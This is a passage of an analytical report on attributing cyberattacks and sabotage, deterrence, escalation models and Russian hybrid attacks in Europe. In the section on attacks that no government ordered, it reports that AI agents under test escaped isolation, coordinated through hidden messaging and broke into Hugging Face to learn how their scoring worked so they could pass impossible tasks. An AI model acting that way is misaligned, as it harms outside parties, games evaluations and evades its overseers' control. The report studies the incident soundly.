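In the short term, naming an attacker disrupts its work. When the NSA and the FBI published details of a program that Russia's GRU used to break into Linux computers, defenders could look for it, and the Russians had to find out how they had been caught and build new tools. This sets back even an attacker that feels no shame. Over several years, governments hope to establish which kinds of attack they will not tolerate. They often accuse a culprit jointly, because an accusation based on secret evidence is more believable when several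 governments endorse it. In the long term, accusations can help shape international law. Georgia, for example, called Russian intrusions a violation of its sovereignty.

Egloff warns that selective naming also gives a government's own public a distorted picture of who attacks whom and can harden hostility towards particular countries. Voters who hear only about Russia and China will suspect them first, which makes it easier for other attackers to frame them.

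More governments now accept these risks. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that in 2025 Czechia blamed a Chinese espionage group and Singapore attributed operations to Chinese actors, despite its delicate position in the region. Rupp's *Striking the Right Balance* (2024) adds that Russia and China now make public accusations too. Unexplained accusations become less persuasive when every side makes them, so Rupp wants governments to explain theirs.

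### Whether accusations, charges and sanctions work

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) counted 24 American criminal cases since 2013 against 93 foreign nationals for state-linked hacking and online influence operations. Sixteen of the cases came after January 2017. Few of the accused were likely to stand trial, so the main question is whether the charges changed what their governments did.

Accusations alone seem to have changed little. In *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), Finnemore and Hollis report that accused states deny the charge or decline to comment, then carry on as before. One reason they give, highlighted in a Jotwell review of the article, is that shaming works only if there is already an agreed norm to break, and cyberspace has few.

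An accusation without a penalty may even be harmful. James Lewis explained in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work. Will Anything?* (2024) that the attackers "know you're not going to do anything". The Strategist, an Australian policy site, compares this to punishing arsonists only by publishing their names. Some would enjoy the fame, and all would learn that they would face no other penalty.

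Sanctions have had more varied effects. In September 2025, RUSI brought together current and former officials, researchers and private-sector experts, who reported the following.

| Target of sanctions | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Russian intelligence officers | Little deterrence; some received praise at home |
| Chinese individuals | Little direct effect |
| Iranian actors | Less access to Western technology and finance |
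| North Korean hackers | Thefts continued, but turning stolen cryptocurrency into money became much harder |
| Criminal groups | Damaged reputations, lost partners and repeated rebranding |

The pattern fits the blame game, since the measures hurt those who need foreign banks, suppliers or partners but barely affect officers with no assets abroad. The evidence is weak, though, because some participants came from governments that impose sanctions, they spoke anonymously, and RUSI itself says that data on assets frozen under the EU's cyber sanctions are minimal. The EU had listed only 17 people and four organisations since 2019, because all 27 members must agree and many will not share the intelligence that would persuade the others.

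The best evidence that charges and threats can influence a major power comes from China in 2014 and 2015. The United States charged Chinese military hackers in 2014 and threatened sanctions the next year. According to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments*, China arrested some hackers on an American list just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, where the two governments reached an understanding on cyber espionage. OODA Loop's *What Is Our China Cyber Indictment Endgame?* describes a temporary fall in spying afterwards. RUSI's participants credited the threat of wider economic measures with some influence on the talks. Unlike a travel ban, which hurts only an employee, a threat to trade hurts the state that gains from the spying. But Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military in those years, which may itself have reduced the hacking.

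Police operations have done more against criminals. In February 2024 an international operation seized the servers of LockBit, a group that rented out ransomware, and exposed its internal data. LockBit soon reappeared online, but its partners no longer trusted it and its activity fell sharply. Chatham House counts this as deterrence. Much of the effect looks more like denial, since losing servers and partners makes attacks harder to carry out whether or not the criminals are afraid.

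Russia's conduct as a state is harder to influence. Hakmeh et al. (2026), in *Holding cyber proxies to account*, argue that its mix of criminals, companies and activists gives it "calibrated deniability" and helps it evade sanctions. Chatham House finds no public evidence that disruption, indictments and sanctions together have reduced Russia's reliance on such proxies. These measures may still have frightened some of the people involved. The United States had a Ukrainian woman, Victoria Dubranova, extradited and charged her over attacks by two pro-Russian groups, which shows volunteers that they may not be safe abroad.

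Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, consider it unclear whether any of these measures has meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. Counting attacks before and after an accusation would not settle this, because governments tend to speak out after an unusually bad run of attacks, when a quieter period would often follow anyway. Attackers who fear exposure may also hide better instead of stopping. A fairer test would compare hacking contractors that governments have sanctioned with similar ones they have identified but never named, though only the governments know who the unnamed ones are.

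## How uncertainty feeds or restrains escalation

A victim that follows the retaliation rule holds back when it is unsure who attacked, so doubt ought to keep conflicts small. But the rule covers only one reprisal at a time. Over months or years, doubt can also cause escalation, an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope. A state may punish an innocent rival, which then retaliates, or it may attack first because it fears a surprise attack.

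### Striking first out of fear

Two rivals that both prefer peace can still end up at war because each suspects the other is about to strike. Schelling described this reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1960. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) examines when it destroys peace. In the paper's model, two groups repeatedly choose between staying peaceful and attacking, and the first attack starts a war. When both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last if it is worth at least as much to each group as a successful surprise attack.

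If their estimates of the value of peace differ even slightly, neither can be certain what the other will do. A group that is close to attacking has to assume that its rival may be close to attacking too, and should treat the two possibilities as about equally likely. Between equally armed groups, peace then survives only if

lasting peace + suffering a surprise attack > launching a surprise attack + both attacking at once

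Each term is the value of that outcome to a group. The figures in the table are invented, with lasting peace worth 100. The last two columns show a group's average result if its rival is as likely to attack as not.

| Weapons on both sides | Launching a surprise attack | Both attacking at once | Suffering a surprise attack | Average if peaceful | Average if attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80 | 25 | 10 | 55 | 52.5 |
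| Conventional, plus malware that can blind the victim's defences | 80 | 25 | −10 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Nuclear | −50 | −100 | −120 | −10 | −75 |

Peace fails in the second row because the malware makes being caught unprepared much worse, even though attacking a peaceful rival is no more rewarding than before. In the third row, war is so destructive that even the side that starts it would regret it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel accordingly find that nuclear weapons typically deter, while weapons of intermediate power may be destabilising. They also find that a promise of outside help for the victim can preserve peace by making a surprise attack less disastrous. Backup systems for a power grid or an air-defence network should help for the same reason.

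In this model, states know who attacked but are unsure what their rival will do next, and intrusions can add to that uncertainty. A state that finds foreign code in its air-defence network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. But a government can pre-empt an attack only if it knows whom to strike, so the argument applies much better to a crisis between two known rivals than to a victim with many suspects.

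### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that a member has cheated by selling more than agreed, or that customers are buying less. The members respond to any low price with a price war that lasts a fixed time. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a period of weak demand. The firms know this but keep having price wars, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped.

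Two states that agree to leave each other's power grids alone are in the same position. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 units a month to each, secretly breaking it brings a one-off gain of 12, and both states suspend it for a while after any suspicious power failure. Such failures follow half of all violations, but also occur in 2 per cent of months without one. A violation therefore makes suspension 48 percentage points more likely. If the suspension lasts two months, the expected loss from cheating is about 9, so each state gains by cheating. If it lasts three months, the expected loss is nearly 14, and both states keep the agreement. Even then, false alarms keep it suspended about 6 per cent of the time.

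The risk of a false alarm also accumulates over time. If the chance of one is 2 per cent each month, two states that retaliate after every alarm have a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.98³⁶) of at least one needless round of punishment in three years. Retaliating only after alarms in two consecutive months nearly removes this danger, provided that the alarms are independent.

| Chance of a false alarm each month | Needless punishment within three years if one alarm is enough | If it takes two months of alarms in a row |
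|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 52% | 1.4% |
| 4% | 77% | 5% |

Waiting for alarms in consecutive months before punishing a rival has two drawbacks. A faulty sensor may give a false alarm every month until somebody repairs it, and a rival that knows the rule can cheat every other month without being punished.

### How one mistake becomes a cycle

The cartel's members all see the same price and end the price war together, but rival states may disagree about what happened, and then each reprisal looks like new aggression. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that take turns to act. A group normally prefers peace if it expects peace and prefers to fight if it expects a fight, but it may instead be permanently hostile. Each group also has a small chance of mistaking a peaceful act for a hostile one. Leaders see only the other side's latest act, so they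 don't know who started an ongoing conflict.

One mistake is enough to start the fighting. The group that made it acts aggressively, the other responds in kind, and both continue. What eventually stops them is the thought that the whole conflict may have begun by accident. If h is the chance that the other group is permanently hostile and e is the chance of a mistake each month, then a leader who sees a hostile act in month t should believe that the other group is permanently hostile with probability

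h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × (1 − (1 − e)ᵗ))

The expression 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ is the same calculation used earlier for false alarms. The longer the two groups have dealt with each other, the more chances there have been for a mistake, and the less either can infer about the other from a hostile act.

Suppose the other side has a 10 per cent chance of being permanently hostile (h), and each month there is a 2 per cent chance that a mistake starts fighting between peaceful groups (e). A hostile act in the first month then means an 85 per cent chance that the other side is permanently hostile. For a hostile act seen after a year, the chance is 34 per cent, and after two years it is 22 per cent. Leaders who will risk a peaceful gesture once the chance drops below 20 per cent will try one in month 30. If the other group is peaceful too, the fighting stops until the next mistake.

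Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that making mistakes vanishingly rare does not eliminate the losses from conflict unless the suspicion of permanent hostility also becomes very small. If mistakes became ten times rarer and the threshold stayed at 20 per cent, a hostile act would be much harder to explain as an accident, so the leaders would have to wait until month 294 to try peace again. Two peaceful groups would spend about a quarter of their time in conflict at either rate of mistakes. With the original rate of mistakes but an h of only 1 per cent, the groups would try peace again in month three.

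Secrecy makes it more plausible to assume that leaders remember so little about covert operations, even though governments have archives. Officials who were never told about their own side's intrusion may take the reprisal for an unprovoked attack. If they learned that their side had started the conflict, they would stop reading the other side's conduct as a sign of hostility. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023), a later survey of such models, separates doubt about a rival's aims from doubt about its actions and doubt about its beliefs. A false alarm can produce all three kinds of doubt, since the accused state must also work out whether its accuser believes the charge.

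### Apologies and forgiveness

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how to stop such cycles. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The best-known strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it, a single accidental defection leads them to take turns punishing each other, and a second accident can leave them both defecting for good.

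*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared remedies for accidental defections. A generous player forgives some defections at random. A contrite player that has defected by accident accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation faster against those that had, and did so without letting others exploit the contrite player.

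Contrition only works if the player at fault knows it is at fault. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found it vulnerable to errors of perception. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, show how it breaks down. Player 2 cooperates, but player 1 mistakenly sees a defection and punishes it. Player 2 believes it has done nothing wrong, so it punishes player 1 for an unprovoked attack. The two keep punishing each other while each waits for the other to apologize.

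False alarms and misidentifications are errors of this kind. If a botched software update stops the cranes at a port and the government blames its neighbour, the neighbour has nothing to apologise for. Contrition suits accidents that the culprit knows it caused. Herrera and Kydd give the example of the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people and which the United States blamed on an outdated map.

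They ran a computer tournament among nine strategies, with a 10 per cent chance of each kind of error. One of the strategies they invented, Don't Look Back in Anger, usually retaliates when the other player exploits it. But it returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual punishment, or after it gains at the other player's expense in one round and loses in the next. It does this even if the other player seems to have started the trouble. The table gives average scores per round, where constant mutual cooperation would earn 5 and constant mutual defection 2.

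| Strategy | Score against itself | Score against a player who always defects | What that player scores against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 2.17 | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| Retaliate only after two defections in a row | 3.53 | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | 3.89 | 1.67 | 3.18 |

Among players who make mistakes, contrition did barely better than permanent conflict. The most forgiving strategy did best but was the easiest to exploit. When successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones declined over 1,000 generations, Don't Look Back in Anger became the most common strategy at most error rates.

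A government can't simply copy the winner, because the ranking depends on how many of its rivals are predators. The tournament also matches only two players at a time, so nobody can blame a player for a third party's act. Still, it shows the drawback of insisting on a confession, since a state that refuses to restore relations until the suspect admits guilt will wait forever if the suspect is innocent.

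### Pretending not to know

Public doubt about who is responsible for an attack can restrain a conflict even when the victim's government knows. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival governments sometimes help keep each other's covert interventions secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American officials knew, partly because they overheard Russian on the radio, but kept quiet. Announcing it would have led to demands at home for a wider war that neither government wanted.

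The Soviet effort to hide the pilots was also evidence to the Americans that Moscow did not want a wider war, because a government that wanted one would have had less reason to hide them. In this case restraint came from the public's ignorance, and it would have survived even if American officials had been certain who the pilots were. A victim that knows who attacked it can let the matter pass only as long as the evidence does not become public.

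Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan apply similar reasoning to hacking in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (2023). They argue that deniability makes it easier for both governments to hold back, and that cyber operations lead to escalation less often than many observers fear. They make an exception for intrusions into the systems that control nuclear weapons, because the victim may fear losing its ability to respond.

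Two governments can't always keep such a secret between them. Nobody outside the armed forces could publish the radio intercepts from Korea, but private companies uncover many computer intrusions and have commercial reasons to announce them. For instance, the Israeli firm Dream published its findings about the AI agents in Taiwan. Once a company has named a culprit, staying silent does the victim's government more harm, as in the blame game of Edwards and colleagues.

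Deniability may also make responses milder without making them rarer, as it seemed to do among Sukin and Hedgecock's West Point cadets.

### What incidents, surveys and wargames show

The best-known data on cyber conflict cover pairs of states with a long history of hostility. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness searched public sources for cyber incidents between such rivals from 2000 to 2014, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (RealClearPublicAffairs, 2019) reports that a later version of the data runs to 2016 and contains 272 operations, of which only 11, or 4 per cent, won even a temporary political concession. Writing for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Valeriano and Jensen conclude that attacks neither lead to further attacks nor deter them.

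This is good evidence that cyberattacks rarely lead to open war, because a war would be public knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller reprisals. Public sources leave out operations that nobody discovered and reprisals that both governments kept secret, which we would expect if Carson is right. The data also can't show that doubt caused the restraint. Most of the operations did little damage, and victims might have ignored them even if they had been certain who was responsible.

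Experiments can separate these explanations. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how to respond to attacks that had the same effects but used different means. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one, so limited damage can't be the whole explanation. People seem to put cyberattacks in a less serious category. Doubt about who was responsible also matters. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found more support for retaliation when both American political parties agreed on who the attacker was.

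*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes another survey experiment, in which 800 people chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time. The researchers read this as a preference for staying out of cyber conflict, but more than half of the choices did not limit escalation, and the result seemed to depend on the kind of government in the scenario. They also ran games in which players represented a weak state, a paramilitary group, a company and a band of hackers, with more mixed results. The state's players tended to use hacking against domestic opponents, who blackmailed the state with leaked information.

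*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the most direct test of the fear of a hidden first strike, a wargame with 580 players. It examined what happens when one side has a secret way into the other's nuclear command system, or suspects that its own system is vulnerable. Fear about vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, though vulnerability did encourage some players to automate nuclear launches or delegate them in advance. Schneider and colleagues were more worried by players who trusted their own hacking tools too much and therefore campaigned more aggressively against the enemy's nuclear forces.

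In the wargame, the players' confidence was more dangerous than their doubt, contrary to what we would expect from the model of surprise attack. But players face no real losses, so they may be calmer than leaders who expect missiles within minutes. The game also tested doubt about whether weapons would work, not doubt about who had attacked.

### Whether the restraint will last

A long run of harmless incidents does not rule out a dangerous one. Even if none of the 272 operations brought the rivals close to war, the risk could be as high as 1.1 per cent for each operation. At that rate, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no such crisis in 272 operations. At the period's average of 16 recorded operations a year, that risk would mean a dangerous crisis about every six years. If AI agents made operations ten times as frequent and each remained as risky, there would be nearly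 two such crises a year.

Future operations may also differ from past ones. Governments chose most of the recorded operations and presumably avoided any they thought would provoke a war. The record therefore shows how victims respond to attacks that the attacker judged safe, but provides little evidence of how they would respond to a reckless or unplanned attack.

Most of the operations also took place in relatively calm periods. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that escalation is more likely in a crisis between the United States and China, for instance over Taiwan, because political reasons for restraint that hold in ordinary times may no longer apply. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues more generally that, depending on the political situation, a hacking operation can ease tensions when a government uses it in place of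 force, or it can start a conflict.

Lohn takes from earlier work the proposition that cyber conflict has not yet escalated out of cyberspace. Israel's 2019 strike on alleged Hamas hackers is at least a partial exception, though it fits the argument about context because Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire. Valeriano and Jensen themselves warned in their Cato Institute paper that a more aggressive American policy was increasing the risk, so they did not expect past restraint to continue regardless of what governments did.

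The two arguments about uncertainty apply to different situations. When the victim has little to lose by waiting, as has nearly always been the case so far, doubt about who attacked gives it a reason to wait. But that doubt becomes a reason to hurry if the victim thinks a second blow could destroy its ability to respond. The evidence for restraint comes almost entirely from cases where the victim had little to lose by waiting.

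### Attacks that no government ordered

The three teenagers' intrusions of 1998 show how a crisis can make a prank look like an act of war. The American investigators, in an inquiry called Solar Sunrise, initially had some reason to suspect Iraq. If traffic through the Gulf was three times as likely with Iraq responsible as with somebody else responsible, its effect would have depended on how much they suspected Iraq already. In a calm year, they might have given Iraq a 5 per cent chance of being behind an intrusion, and the traffic would have raised that to 14 per cent. With American forces preparing for possible action against Iraq, they might have started at 30 per cent, and the same traffic would have raised that to 56 per cent. The crisis gave Iraq a motive without giving the teenagers any reason to stop. It also made a mistake more dangerous, because an American reprisal could have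 started the war that both sides were preparing for.

Both governments in that case could at least have assumed that a person had chosen the target. No person chose Hugging Face as the target of the break-in there in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, and the agents broke into the platform on their own initiative. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

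According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the company first reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them.

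If the target had been a government's computers and nobody had come forward, the victim would have seen hundreds of attackers working together for days without demanding a ransom or trying to sell anything. By Lindsay's reasoning, such an ambitious operation points to a state. The attackers' interest in scoring software would have been puzzling. Few investigators would have guessed that the attackers were trying to pass a test, and they could have explained the interest as spying on AI research.

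The invented figures below show how much depends on whether investigators think of that possibility. The second column gives the chance that each kind of culprit would leave such evidence.

| Culprit | Probability before the evidence | Chance of such evidence | Probability afterwards | Probability afterwards if investigators ignore runaway agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 70% | 5% | 65% | 93% |
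| Criminals | 28% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| A company's runaway agents | 2% | 80% | 30% | – |

Suppose a government retaliates only when it is 90 per cent confident who attacked it. It would hold back if its investigators considered all three explanations, but would strike an innocent state if they left out the last. Better forensic work on the machines might not correct the error. For example, investigators who traced the traffic to an American company's servers could still suspect that the American government had used the company as cover.

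The accused state would deny everything, as guilty states also do, and would regard the reprisal as unprovoked. Contrition fails in the tournament when this kind of error of perception occurs. Both sides would recognise the attack as an accident only if the company admitted responsibility and showed its records. OpenAI did come forward, but a company that feared lawsuits, or had not noticed what its agents were doing, might stay silent.

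For two states trying to keep an agreement, an attack that neither ordered has the same effect as a false alarm. If runaway agents raised the monthly chance of such an alarm from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance of a needless round of punishment within three years would rise from 52 to 77 per cent. Waiting for a second alarm before punishing would help less than if alarms were independent, because a group of agents that keeps pursuing the same goal can set off several in a row.

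## Sabotage in Europe as a test of the theory

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have faced both real attacks and possible false alarms. Arsonists have burned warehouses, ships have dragged anchors across undersea cables, and drones have disrupted airports. The governments blame Russia for many of these incidents, and Russia denies waging a hybrid war.

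The incidents have become more frequent, so deterrence by punishment seems to be failing. The victims may be too unsure who is responsible to retaliate, or they may be sure enough but afraid that retaliating would widen the war. Their responses may also be too slow, and too divided among police, regulators and armed forces, to hurt the sponsor.

### What the counts include

In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), Seth Jones counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Transport and government targets each made up 27 per cent of the attacks, and critical infrastructure and industry each made up 21 per cent. RUSI's *Russia sabotage* (2025) gives similar totals of several acts in 2022 and 30 in 2024.

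The newest figures show a further rise but differ on its size. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which found a 16 per cent rise in the 12 months to September 2026 compared with the year before. Germany and Poland remained the main targets. Arson and the use of explosive devices both increased, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). A report by the risk consultancy Dragonfly, published the same week, found a rise of 62 per cent, according to Cole's *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (2026). Dragonfly's report also covers espionage and assassination attempts, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Flannery and Lopez Garrido (2026), in *Sabotage, drones and airspace violations*,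 note that there is no agreed definition of a hybrid threat.

Researchers also differ in how they decide that an incident was Russian. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC include a case only if they can "confidently" attribute it to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022* (2026). *Testing the waters* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, maps suspected Russian activity that nobody has directly attributed to Russia.

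| Who counted | Where and when | Incidents | What they included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | Europe, February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Attacks and plots confidently attributed to Russia |
| ACLED | Europe, 2022 to spring 2025 | 190 | Suspected attacks with physical damage and serious disruption |
| German security agencies | Germany, 2025 | 320 | Suspected sabotage attempts |

Germany's figure for one year is more than twice ICCT's figure for all of Europe over four years. Some of the German cases are probably accidents or ordinary crimes, and others may be unproven Russian attacks. A count that requires proof leaves out the most deniable attacks, so it cannot show how often attribution fails.

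Strict counts also lag behind events. ICCT and GLOBSEC added 41 incidents in February 2026, but only 12 of these had happened since mid-2025 and 20 dated from 2024, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage, finds international report* (2026). ICCT also added an arson attack from autumn 2023 after Latvia disclosed that it had charged four people. The latest year is therefore usually the least complete, which makes any recent increase look smaller than it is. But police who expect Russian sabotage look harder for it, which makes the increase look larger.

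### Disposable recruits

According to Dragonfly, Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of the incidents before 2022 but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024. After the invasion, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russian services turned to local criminals and people they recruited online. Cabrita-Mendes (2026), in *Atos russos de sabotagem sobem 16% na Europa*, calls these recruits disposable because the services use them to avoid a direct link to Moscow if the police catch one.

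Using recruits can make the sponsor much harder to identify, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the police catch the culprit in 40 per cent of arson attacks. If every culprit is a Russian officer, the police can identify the sponsor in all of those cases. If the culprits are recruits who took orders from an anonymous account, and the police can trace the account in one case out of five, they still catch the culprit in 40 per cent of attacks but identify the sponsor in only 8 per cent.

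The police sometimes trace a recruit's employer. In 2025 a British court convicted three men over a fire at a London warehouse that held equipment bound for Ukraine, RFE/RL reported. Prosecutors linked the plot to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Cabrita-Mendes adds that the Russian services increasingly use specialists who can handle explosives. By Lindsay's reasoning, specialists should be easier to trace, because a service has to find and trust them. ICCT notes that one recent perpetrator reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence.

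### The Eagle S

The tanker Eagle S belonged to what Western officials call Russia's shadow fleet, old, obscurely owned ships that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. On 25 December 2024 it damaged five cables in Finland's exclusive economic zone, the waters beyond its territorial sea where the country has rights over resources but not full sovereignty.

*Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Finnish authorities contacted the Eagle S at 3.20 p.m., after the first cable failed. The crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The ship then dragged its port anchor for about 90 kilometres, cutting four more cables in just over three hours. Armed Finnish units boarded it by helicopter soon afterwards, and the crew did not resist.

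Prosecutors charged the captain and two other officers in August 2025. On 3 October the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because it thought Finland had no jurisdiction. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the court treated the anchor-dragging as an "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. Under Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only a ship's flag state or the accused person's own country may prosecute over such an incident. On that reading, only the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, and Georgia and India, the officers' home countries, could prosecute.

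The prosecution appealed, and on 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal ruled that Finland did have jurisdiction. The court accepted that the anchor might at first have dropped by accident, but not that the crew's conduct after the authorities called was accidental. It sent the case back for trial, though the three men had already left Finland. In late October, Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported a request for leave to appeal to the Supreme Court.

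Finland therefore identified the ship and its crew within hours. Nearly two years later, it has no verdict on whether the crew meant to cut the cables, and nobody has publicly shown that a government ordered them to. The crew's false answer is weak evidence of sabotage, because a crew that had damaged a cable by accident would also have reason to lie. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of sabotage at 30 per cent. If 95 per cent of saboteurs and 60 per cent of careless crews would lie, the lie raises that chance only to about 40 per cent.

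### Two other ships

Finland did better a year later. On 31 December 2025 it seized the Fitburg, a cargo ship sailing from St Petersburg to Israel, after the ship had dragged an anchor chain along the seabed for about 130 kilometres. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. The captain will appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable Sabotage* (2026).

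Evidence of intent was much stronger in the Fitburg case than in the Eagle S case. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked, that the anchor was up when the ship left port, and that somebody lowered it before the ship left Russian waters. The ship kept dragging it for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. The court concluded that the aim was to do as much harm to society as possible. But the prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered, and the court named no sponsor in its reported findings.

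The container ship Newnew Polar Bear dragged its anchor through the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in October 2023. Hong Kong, the ship's flag state, prosecuted its captain. According to Mok's *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (2026), prosecutors dropped the main charge on 18 November 2026, reportedly because they could not find key witnesses.

| Ship | Crew's intent | Sponsor | Result by early December 2026 |
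|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear, 2023 | No finding; captain said it was an accident | None shown | Main charge dropped; captain fined about $500 for lesser offences |
| Eagle S, 2024 | No verdict | None shown | Court of Appeal ordered a trial; accused have left Finland |
| Fitburg, 2025 | Deliberate, according to the District Court | None shown | Two prison sentences; captain to appeal |

### If many of the incidents were accidents

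Martin reports that officials in several countries around the North and Baltic seas are increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin did not direct them. Accidents with fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 faults in the world's undersea cables each year. In early 2025 Swedish prosecutors concluded that the ship Vezhen had damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia by accident.

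The Fitburg verdict came after those officials spoke, and it weakens the case that all the breaks were accidents. It is still consistent with their view that the Kremlin was not involved, since a crew can act deliberately without government orders.

Punishing Russia for accidents would weaken deterrence, as other false alarms do, because Russia would risk sanctions even if it ordered no attack. If accidents alone broke a cable in half of all years and the allies imposed sanctions after every break, ordering an attack could raise Russia's chance of sanctions in a given year by at most 50 percentage points.

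Drone flights are harder to identify as deliberate attacks than arson or bombings, which are rarely accidental. When drone sightings halted flights at Munich airport in October 2025, the authorities could not be sure who had flown the drones. After about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, their type and origin were clear, but President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake.

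### NATO's line

NATO's members have spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about how to respond to sabotage. Under Article 5 of the alliance's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each must take the action it considers necessary, which need not be war.

In mid-September, УНН's *У НАТО заговорили про статтю 5 через російські гібридні атаки* reported that NATO allies were discussing sabotage and cyberattacks but had reached no consensus on using Article 5. Experts and diplomats quoted in Euronews' *NATO's deterrence increasingly undermined by lack of response to Russian 'hybrid' attacks* (2026) warned that weak responses were making Moscow more willing to take risks. In October, Lithuania's ambassador to NATO, Darius Jauniškis, said in an interview in Daily Baltic's *Jauniškis says NATO's threshold is an open attack* (2026) that invoking Article 5 would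 require clear attribution and identifiable military action, and that police and intelligence services should deal with sabotage first.

On 1 December a senior NATO official told reporters that hybrid attacks could become serious enough for the allies to invoke Article 5. As an example of Russia's growing willingness to risk lives, the official cited a drone carrying military-grade munitions at Leipzig, where somebody tried to attack a Ukrainian transport plane in August. BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО* adds that the official thought firm responses would reduce the risk of a larger war. NATO could also respond with a different kind of action from the attack, for instance by answering a cyberattack with sanctions, expulsions or changes in where it keeps its forces.

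The allies could not agree that week on a joint statement, according to Jutarnji list's *Propala šansa da NATO postigne prijelomni dogovor* (2026).

Jauniškis and the official may both be right about NATO's policy, since a hybrid attack could become violent enough to count as military action. But neither said how violent it would have to be. An attacker that does not know where the line is may stay well below it. It may also escalate step by step and learn from each weak response that the line is higher than it had feared.

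### Comparing the explanations

Weak attribution explains the ship cases well. Investigators could not prove who had given the orders, and no court has found that the crew of the Eagle S or the Newnew Polar Bear intended the damage. Weak attribution explains less of the arson campaign, where governments have repeatedly named Russian intelligence and ICCT and GLOBSEC have identified 172 perpetrators.

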